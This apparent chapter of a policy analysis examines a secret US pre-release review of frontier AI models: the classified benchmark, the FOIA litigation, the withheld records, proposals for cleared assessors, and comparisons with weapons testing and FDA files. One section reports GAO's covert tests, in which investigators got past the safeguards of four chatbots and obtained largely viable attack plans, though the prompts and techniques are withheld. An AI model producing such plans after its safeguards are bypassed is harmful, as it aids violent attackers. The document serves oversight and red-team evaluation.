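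Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public gets it. News reports often describe the government's access as 30 days before release, which wrongly suggests that the public gets the model next.

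If the imagined company had gone through this process in January, government testers might have had the model for most of that month. A hospital group chosen as a trusted partner could then have used it in February to look for security weaknesses in its own network, before any criminal could buy it. The order separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

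The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Section 3 includes no provision for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI isn't mentioned either, and its parent department is listed only as one of the bodies to consult.

Section 3 also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models, so a developer can release a model without the review. But this disclaimer applies only to section 3, and the order doesn't change agencies' other legal powers.

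The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June it told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models abroad or to let foreign nationals, including its own employees, use them. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't exclude only foreigners at such short notice. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

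Developers may well have concluded that cooperating is safer. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the voluntary review could be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The commentary also says that the 30-day window replaced an earlier plan for 90 days.

### Secrecy that the order did not require

About a week after the signing, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement about the three new companies. The centre kept testing models for the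 government's own use.

A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but wouldn't reveal what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

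The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Officials presented the finished framework to a group that included Meta, Nvidia and the three companies that had seen the draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered.

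The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) gives two defences of the secrecy: national security and that the document was still evolving. The second is weak because developers' own safety frameworks evolve too, and California still requires large developers to publish them. Officials could have dealt with the problem by publishing the document with a version number and a date. The national security argument is stronger for some parts of the framework than for others, but officials withheld all of it.

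Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excluded open models, which anyone can download, and didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If the leak is accurate, a developer who read the whole framework could still be unsure whether its model was covered. The Daily Signal reported a day later that the administration was considering adding open models.

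The table separates what the order made secret from what officials decided to keep to themselves.

| Item | What the order says about secrecy | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Classified | Kept it secret |
| Threshold | Part of the classified process | Kept it secret |
| A model's assessment | Officials may share it with developers and researchers | Published none |
| Whether a model is covered | Nothing | Made no commitment to announce it |
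| Framework | Nothing | Called it unclassified in August but withheld it |
| Names of trusted partners | Nothing | Withheld them |
| CAISI's own reports | Nothing | Told the centre to stop publishing |

Access to a model also comes with nondisclosure requirements, which the framework is supposed to specify. These could protect a developer's trade secrets without covering the government's conclusions. Until somebody publishes the terms, outsiders can't tell whether a missing result is classified, covered by a contract or simply unpublished.

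In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say whether one had taken place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman, its CEO, mentioned it to Axios.

CAISI's reports hadn't resumed by 8 November, three months after the framework was completed. The original instruction was to stop while the government implemented the order. Officials could argue that the government is still implementing it, but the pause has no end date, which makes it hard to distinguish from a ban.

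### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often sues the government for records, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

Protect Democracy requested six categories of records about the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under another part of the order. It sought the rules, the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

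Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for a *Vaughn index* in case of a refusal. This is a list in which an agency describes each record it withholds and gives the legal ground, named after the 1973 court case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. If officials couldn't separate the secret parts of a document from the rest, Protect Democracy asked them to state what proportion was secret and how it was spread through the text.

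The agencies were slow to respond. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had few staff to search for and review records. OSTP refused to accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email, according to a declaration by Protect Democracy's lawyers (2026). By 1 September, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce bureau had acknowledged the request.

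Protect Democracy sued that day. It argued that the case was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the rules could be out of date before an ordinary case ended. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the supporting documents, including a motion for a preliminary injunction and a declaration from Senator Josh Becker.

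Within two weeks, OSTP produced the first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the conversation.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms given to companies in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority. Protect Democracy expected a schedule for producing them.

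Instead, ONCD sent a letter on 30 October that covered all four agencies and withheld everything. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, and claimed that they couldn't separate out any passage for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the letter as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

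### Reading the list of secret records

The letter came with a Vaughn index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail.

| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
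| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners: emails and one Commerce Department letter | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. Exemption 5 covers privileged material inside the government, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision.

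These 30 lines are more informative than the 132 pages of grey boxes. The framework is only seven pages long, and its date supports the official's claim that the government met its deadline of 1 August. A company deciding whether to take part now knows to expect a short document that probably leaves a lot to officials' judgement.

The claim of Exemption 1 is harder to reconcile with earlier statements. In August the White House official treated the framework as unclassified, but by the end of October the government was withholding it partly as classified. The official may have been wrong, only some passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the document after Protect Democracy requested it. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows officials to classify a document after a request, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official.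 If that happened, there should be a record of who classified it and when.

The letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. This wording falls between the "serious" damage that defines Secret information and the "exceptionally grave" damage that defines Top Secret. A court could ask which level officials chose for the framework and whether they marked each paragraph as the classification rules require.

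Exemption 5 also fits the framework poorly. It usually protects advice that officials exchange before a decision, not the rule they adopt, and the White House had called the framework complete. Officials had also gone through it with companies outside the government. The government might reply that the framework was still changing, so the July text was only a stage in its deliberations. A judge would have to decide whether officials were already applying the framework to models.

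The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date of the framework, so officials were telling developers which partners could have early access while still writing the rules. The first message came a day before the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, so some of the early ones may concern that model. The last is dated two weeks after Astra's release, so it might concern a different model or access to the abilities that OpenAI had held back from the public.

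The government justifies withholding the messages by claiming that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. If so, being an existing customer of a frontier developer may be an organisation's best route to early access. A small hospital that isn't a customer could be left out however badly it needs to check its network. The index doesn't give the criteria for choosing partners or show whether officials ever rejected a name.

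The number of messages doesn't show how many partners there were, because one email could list 50 organisations and ten could discuss the same one. The 28 messages could likewise concern more or fewer than 28 models. At most, the index suggests that more than one developer received such messages and that officials treated at least one model as covered.

The only document the government cited on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE was the draft order of 24 May, written nine days before the president signed the final version. The draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The four defendant agencies didn't list a longer legal opinion, but one may exist elsewhere, since the Justice Department isn't a defendant.

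Protect Democracy had asked for the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists no such record. The agencies may never have written the terms down, or the search may have missed them. Protect Democracy could cite the missing entry to challenge the adequacy of the search, which would be hard to do without the index.

The index can't show how any model performed, because the narrowed request didn't cover test results and neither the NSA nor CAISSI was among the agencies that searched. The list also mistakenly assigns the same page number to two records, though counting that page only once gives the total of 60. Bot Mutiny's article of 6 November found no court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy in the case documents it reviewed, so those grounds remain claims by one side.

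### Arguments about the review

The strongest argument for the review is that it gives defenders a head start. If government testers learn in January that a model can break into a common type of network, they can warn its owners before criminals get the model. The Congressional Research Service agrees that early access could help the government detect vulnerabilities and potential misuse sooner. A benchmark that developers can't see is also harder to train for.

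Developers may gain too. In June Anthropic suspended public access to two models with almost no notice, because of export rules that nobody had applied to an AI model before. A company might well prefer a fixed testing period with rules to protect its secrets. Altman called Astra's review "productive". He has good reason to stay on good terms with the reviewers, but few people outside the government have seen the process as closely.

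The Congressional Research Service lists ways the review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might not be enough to find the danger. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also attract thieves. The public can't judge how serious these weaknesses are without knowing who takes part and how long the tests last.

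Hickok is concerned that developers' staff without a security clearance may never learn their own model's score. Without it, they may not know what to fix. Under the order, officials decide whether to tell them.

In the Daily Signal, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Test questions can help a developer cheat or an attacker practise, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would use a rule about who may apply for early access.

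The names of trusted partners are a harder case. Each partner holds a powerful model before the public does, so thieves could use a published list to learn where else to look for it. That is a reason to delay publishing the names until the model is on sale, but not to hide how many partners there are or how officials choose them. Without that information, a competitor could never find out whether it missed early access because of a security concern or because it lacked connections.

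The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the group told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. His point applies to the draft order in the Vaughn index. Lawyers can keep their advice confidential while the agency names the statute it relies on, but the government hasn't named one for the framework. If officials think they don't need a specific statute because the review is voluntary, they could say so in one sentence.

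Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that secret rules make it impossible to hold officials to account in the usual ways. Congress can't oversee terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and a company that officials leave out has no way to know why. The group also contrasts the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face breach, after which OpenAI and METR published detailed reports within about six weeks. Both reports had gaps, and OpenAI limited METR's work, but the reports show that an organisation can explain a serious failure in detail without publishing everything it knows.

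Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, warned in an email quoted by Marcus that such secrecy invites corruption as well as honest mistakes. No public evidence shows whether officials have chosen trusted partners as favours, but the withheld messages could settle the question.

More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked the administration to release information about the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Five Democratic senators had written to the administration in August about its "opaque" standards for judging whether a model threatens national security, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed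 his own FOIA request, arguing that the agencies running the programme can't claim executive privilege.

### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

In autumn 2026 CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two directors had already left that year. The first left in April, within days of starting, after the White House asked him to resign, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, has been acting director.

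On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

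The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on 8 November, describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Because the two reports came from different sources, the existence of the arrangement is fairly well supported, but its terms are not.

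Critics fear officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, as its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

An informal line of reporting can leave gaps in a review record. If a supervisor at the Commerce Department asks a tester to change a conclusion, the request should leave a trace in the department's files, but a phone call from the White House may not. Cairncross was also among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing in June. If he now supervises its leaders, he can influence both what the testers conclude and whether anyone outside the government reads it.

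Outsiders can't notice such a change while the centre's reports remain unpublished. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, other researchers could test the model themselves and compare results, which they can't do with a finding that stays inside the government.

### A bill to make the tests compulsory

Some members of Congress object more to the review being voluntary than to its secrecy. On the day Trump signed the order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, called it a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*). He wanted to require developers to share dangerous models with the government and operators of critical infrastructure before release.

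On 18 September he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to Mills, the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the tests would cover more dangers than the order's benchmark.

The bill would remove one weakness of the present system, which is that developers can decline to take part. It might do little about the secrecy. Mills mentions no duty to publish the results, the threshold or even the fact that a review took place. The NSA is also less likely to publish these than CAISI was, since most of the NSA's work is classified. If the results stayed secret, customers would still have to rely on the government's word.

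Congress could require both testing and publication. The Congressional Research Service mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security tests for frontier models. Neither proposal had reached a floor vote by 20 September.

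## Judging a release when the review record is secret

A hospital group considering buying a new model may learn only that the model "passed government review". How reassuring that is depends on how often the review misses dangerous models, which the group probably won't know if the record is secret.

### How much a pass is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 10 per cent are unsafe. Two possible reviews both pass 95 per cent of the safe models, but one is much better than the other at catching unsafe ones.

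| | Strict review | Lax review |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| All models that pass | 875 | 945 |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe | 20/875 = 2.3% | 90/945 = 9.5% |

Before any review, the chance that a model was unsafe was 10 per cent. Passing the strict review lowers that chance to below 2.5 per cent, while passing the lax one barely changes it. Both lead to the same announcement, so someone who doesn't know the review's error rate can't tell how likely the model is to be unsafe.

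Publishing the overall pass rate wouldn't show whether the review was strict. A rate of 94.5 per cent could come from the lax review in the table, or from a strict review of a much safer group in which fewer than 1 per cent of the models were unsafe.

Officials could estimate the share of unsafe models that pass, without revealing any test questions, by secretly submitting models they already know to be dangerous. If two out of ten passed, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for that share would be 6 to 51 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, a model that passed would then have a 0.7 to 5.6 per cent chance of being unsafe. The range is wide, but even its upper end is well below 9.5 per cent. The main weakness is that the planted models might be easier to catch than real ones.

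### Seven questions for an outsider

An outsider should ask the questions below in order, because asking about the standard is of little use if nobody reviewed the model. The last column covers the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

| Question | What an outsider can't conclude without an answer | What the public knows about the American review |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a review? | That anyone outside the company examined the model | Neither side has to say |
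| Which version did the reviewers test? | That the result applies to the product on sale | Nobody has to publish it |
| Which risks did they test for? | That the model is safe in any particular respect | The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities |
| Who did the testing? | That the testers were competent and had no stake in the result | The NSA has the leading role, but officials don't have to name the testers |
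| What standard did they use? | That a pass was hard to get | The threshold is classified |
| Could they stop the release? | That the reviewers approved of it | The order gives them no such power |
| What changed afterwards? | That the result still applies | Nobody has to publish it |

Suppose the government had tested the imagined company's build 0117 in January, and the company then advertised the model as "government reviewed". The claim would still be true in August, after somebody had switched off the monitor. It would also be true if the testers had warned against releasing the model.

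"Passed" may be the wrong word for this review. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, reads the order to mean that the NSA's director determines which models are covered, but that a covered model can still be sold. A model below the threshold for coverage could be dangerous in ways that nobody tested.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the voluntary arrangements could become expectations. If they did, a developer might delay a release because officials objected, and the public wouldn't know about the objection or the reasons for it.

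Officials could safely publish answers to some of the questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to release the framework. The framework might show who does the testing and what happens after a worrying result, but it wouldn't show which models officials had tested.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking benchmark classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, for deciding which models need a review. Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. With a public screen, customers could at least tell when a model should have had a review.

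### Who can get inside the record

Outsiders who can't read the record may have to rely on someone who can. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who sees the record | How fast | What they may say publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Members and cleared staff | Days if officials cooperate, months if they resist | Unclassified conclusions, and whether officials refused to answer |
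| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress | Cleared auditors | Usually many months | An unclassified report, often with details removed |
| Inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog | Cleared investigators | Months to years | An unclassified report or summary |
| Private inspection by a judge | The judge, and sometimes cleared court staff | Months to years, as part of a lawsuit | A ruling on the secrecy, and any passages the judge orders released |
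| Cleared advisory panel | Experts chosen by the agency | Weeks to months | Usually only what the agency approves |
| Protected whistleblower | An employee who already has access, then an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee | Possibly about three weeks to reach Congress | Nothing classified |

Congress can act quickly, but a committee has to know what to ask for. Hickok points out that the order requires no summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Tech Policy Press describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. That notice would give them a reason to ask for a model's file, but only after something had gone wrong.

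GAO is slower, but it writes its own conclusions and is used to explaining secret work in public. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) describes a GAO report on weapons cybersecurity. Readers learned that one weapons programme took months to apply patches due within three weeks, and that some operators saw so many warnings that they ignored signs of a simulated break-in.

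GAO has done the same for airport security. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*, the unclassified version of one report said that a process set up in 2015 to fix weaknesses in airport screening had not yet resolved any of the weaknesses it had identified. This is a serious criticism, but publishing it doesn't help anyone smuggle a weapon onto a plane. GAO could write a similar sentence about an AI review, such as "officials tested nine models and did not check whether the versions on sale were the same."

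In a case such as Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework, a judge can read the withheld pages in private and order officials to release some of them. But the judge would rule only on whether the secrecy was lawful, and wouldn't have to decide whether the tests were any good. Courts also usually give officials' views on national security a lot of weight.

Inspectors general and advisory panels could examine the tests directly. An inspector general works inside the agency but can report to Congress, which makes an inspector general harder for officials to ignore. A panel may have more expertise in AI, but the agency usually picks its members and can decide what they see. If panel members can't publish a dissent, even a short unclassified one, the public has little reason to treat their silence as approval.

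A whistleblower may be the only person who knows that something is missing from the review record. The law for intelligence agencies lets an employee take an urgent concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress. These rules don't protect an employee who gives classified test results to a journalist, so customers may never hear about a complaint that Congress takes seriously.

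### A proposal for cleared assessors

On 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed bringing outside scientists into the classified review. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA both helps set the benchmark and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the necessary expertise can catch the agency's mistakes. A false alarm could delay a harmless model, and a miss could let a dangerous one go on sale without the right safeguards.

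Liu wants the Pentagon to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are usually run by universities or non-profits. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already do classified work, and limits on their outside contracts prevent them from relying on AI developers for funding.

The process would have five steps:

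1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code versions.
4. It sends the Pentagon a classified report with its methods, its results and one of three findings for each standard: "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
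5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The proposal's full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so running costs would be about $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. They would need 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work a year, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon to buy from such centres. Liu calls the staffing estimate very general and hypothetical, and wants the Pentagon and the centres to produce a formal cost estimate.

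Even the low estimate for running costs is twice the annual budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Liu considered giving CAISI the job but doubted it had the money and staff to finish enough evaluations within 30 days. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would instead create a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. That might lead to more openness, because the department has published evaluations before.

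The October plan would improve the record. If the NSA's director overruled a centre, the file would contain the centre's technical report with the opposite finding, which an inspector general or a congressional committee could later use. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of developers, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would pay them. Liu concedes that the centres aren't perfectly insulated, but argues that they would still be better than the current arrangement.

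The centres also couldn't do much about a badly chosen threshold. They would measure models against the government's standard, so even a perfectly accurate test could clear a model that should have raised serious concern.

The main change for the public would be in how trusted partners are chosen. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for them, after public comment, at a one-time cost of $2.5 million. A partner would have to show why it needs the model, protect it and log its use. Being a developer's customer wouldn't be enough to qualify, which would help small hospitals that aren't customers.

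The technical reports would remain classified. The proposal would be more useful to customers if the government also published, once a year, how many models received each of the three findings and how often the director disagreed with a centre. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year, those totals would give attackers almost no useful information.

### GAO's covert tests of four AI platforms

Sometimes an outsider can test the product instead of relying on the review record. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, GAO investigators secretly tried in spring 2026 to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. GAO published the results on 18 November.

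According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms produced information that could help an attacker, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded every time, for instance by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The information wasn't new, but GAO was concerned that the platforms had combined it into workable plans within hours, work that might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

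The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one plan proposed an attack on a date when no event was scheduled, and others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. For safety reasons, the investigators didn't test every instruction.

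The developers raised several objections, some of them good. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison group working without AI. The tests therefore couldn't measure *uplift*, the help a model gives beyond what someone could already do. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The lack of that measurement weakens GAO's contrast between hours and weeks.

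GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between platforms. Each platform was tested on only one of the two scenarios, so a difference between two platforms' results could come from the scenarios.

OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT contributed from what investigators added through their own experience and outside research. The distinction matters because a skilled investigator might turn a vague answer into a workable plan. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided usable information.

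All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to rerun the requests behind 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company verified this. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones.

GAO withheld the prompts, the details of the attacks and the techniques for getting past safeguards, which criminals could copy. It also concealed which platform gave which result. That protects less, but customers don't lose much, because they know that all four platforms failed and that a ranking would be unreliable.

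Developers may lose more than other readers when evaluation results are secret. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could give each company the prompts used on that company's platform without making them public.

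The tests are good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards on four widely used products that spring, but they can't fully replace a review record. GAO could test only products it could buy, so its method wouldn't work for a model before release. The investigators also couldn't find out whether a release committee had known about the weaknesses, or why it had accepted them.

### Two versions of the Pentagon's weapons reports

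An office can report on secret work every year and still tell the public a good deal, as American weapons testing shows. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The U.S. Code requires the armed services to send the director their operational test results promptly and lets the director place observers at the tests.

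The director also reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapons are effective and suitable for combat. Under another section of the U.S. Code, the defence committees in Congress must receive these reports with "precisely the same content" as the versions given to the secretary of defense. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for officials to soften a test report before Congress read it.

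The office's annual report is meant for a wider audience. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) reported that the office would issue two versions of the next report. The fuller version, for Congress and the Pentagon only, would contain *controlled unclassified information*, which agencies restrict even though it isn't classified.

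The public version released in January 2022 left out performance data on more than 20 weapons programmes, including the Ford-class aircraft carrier, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, then obtained and published the restricted version. Inside Defense, a trade publication, quoted the group's finding that the F-35 fighter fleet had been available only 61 per cent of the time on average.

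That figure was embarrassing, but it is hard to tell how much it would have helped an enemy. Breaking Defense read the restricted F-35 section closely and found little that would surprise people who followed the programme. The other sections may have held more sensitive material, so some of the cuts may have been justified.

In a letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition to Pentagon*, twelve organisations asked the Pentagon to put all unclassified information in the public report. Congress changed the law in 2022. If the director sends Congress a classified or controlled report, the U.S. Code now requires a version that is unclassified and needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". The office went back to a single public report in January 2023, although its director, Nickolas Guertin, still defended the earlier restrictions (Breaking Defense, 2023).

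According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon has since removed 25 years of the annual reports from public view, arguing that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses. Officials could make the same argument about almost any AI evaluation. The 2022 amendment requires the director to send an open version to Congress, but not to keep it on a public website. A law on AI reviews should require both, and customers should save copies of whatever developers and agencies publish.

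The office has also lost many of its staff since May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests for 173 weapons programmes. Some of the remaining staff had to cover fields outside their expertise, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified work. A legal requirement to report doesn't ensure that anyone has time to check what goes into the report.

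Weapons are a poor comparison for commercial AI in other ways. The Pentagon can demand access to a weapon because it is the buyer, whereas an AI developer can decline the voluntary review. A weapons programme lasts for decades, so an annual report is still useful, but a developer could release and retire a model between two reports. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it for faults, which an enemy can't do with an F-35.

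### Publishing drug reviews

Hickok contrasts the order with government reviews of drugs, vehicles and building projects, where the public gets some combination of published criteria, a chance to comment, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. Of these, drug approval is the most like a release decision, because officials judge a company's product before it goes on sale.

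The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publish its file on a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The file includes the agency's scientific reviews and a summary that notes disagreements within the review team and how they were resolved. The file also names the officials who took part in the decision, if they consent. Before publishing the file, the FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

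Under such a rule, the public could have read about the imagined company's four-to-one vote by 22 March, five months before the hospital attack. The hospitals would have known about the objection to the release and about the attacks the monitor had missed. They could then have asked the company for better protection or bought a different model.

The FDA can publish so much partly because companies can't lawfully sell a new drug without its approval and so have to accept publication. If a voluntary AI review came with the same publication rule, developers might stay out of it. Publication would therefore work best if Congress also made the review compulsory.

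Drug review files are usually safer to publish than AI review files. A reviewer's account of a heart drug's side effects helps doctors and is of little use to a criminal, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help both defenders and attackers. An AI file would therefore need more redactions, particularly in the transcripts and the descriptions of weak safeguards.

A drug also stays the same after approval unless the company applies to change it, whereas a file published in March on an AI model might be out of date by June. The developer would therefore have to add an entry for every significant change. The FDA's 30-day rule applies only to approved drugs, so a similar rule for AI would leave out models that companies use internally but never release.
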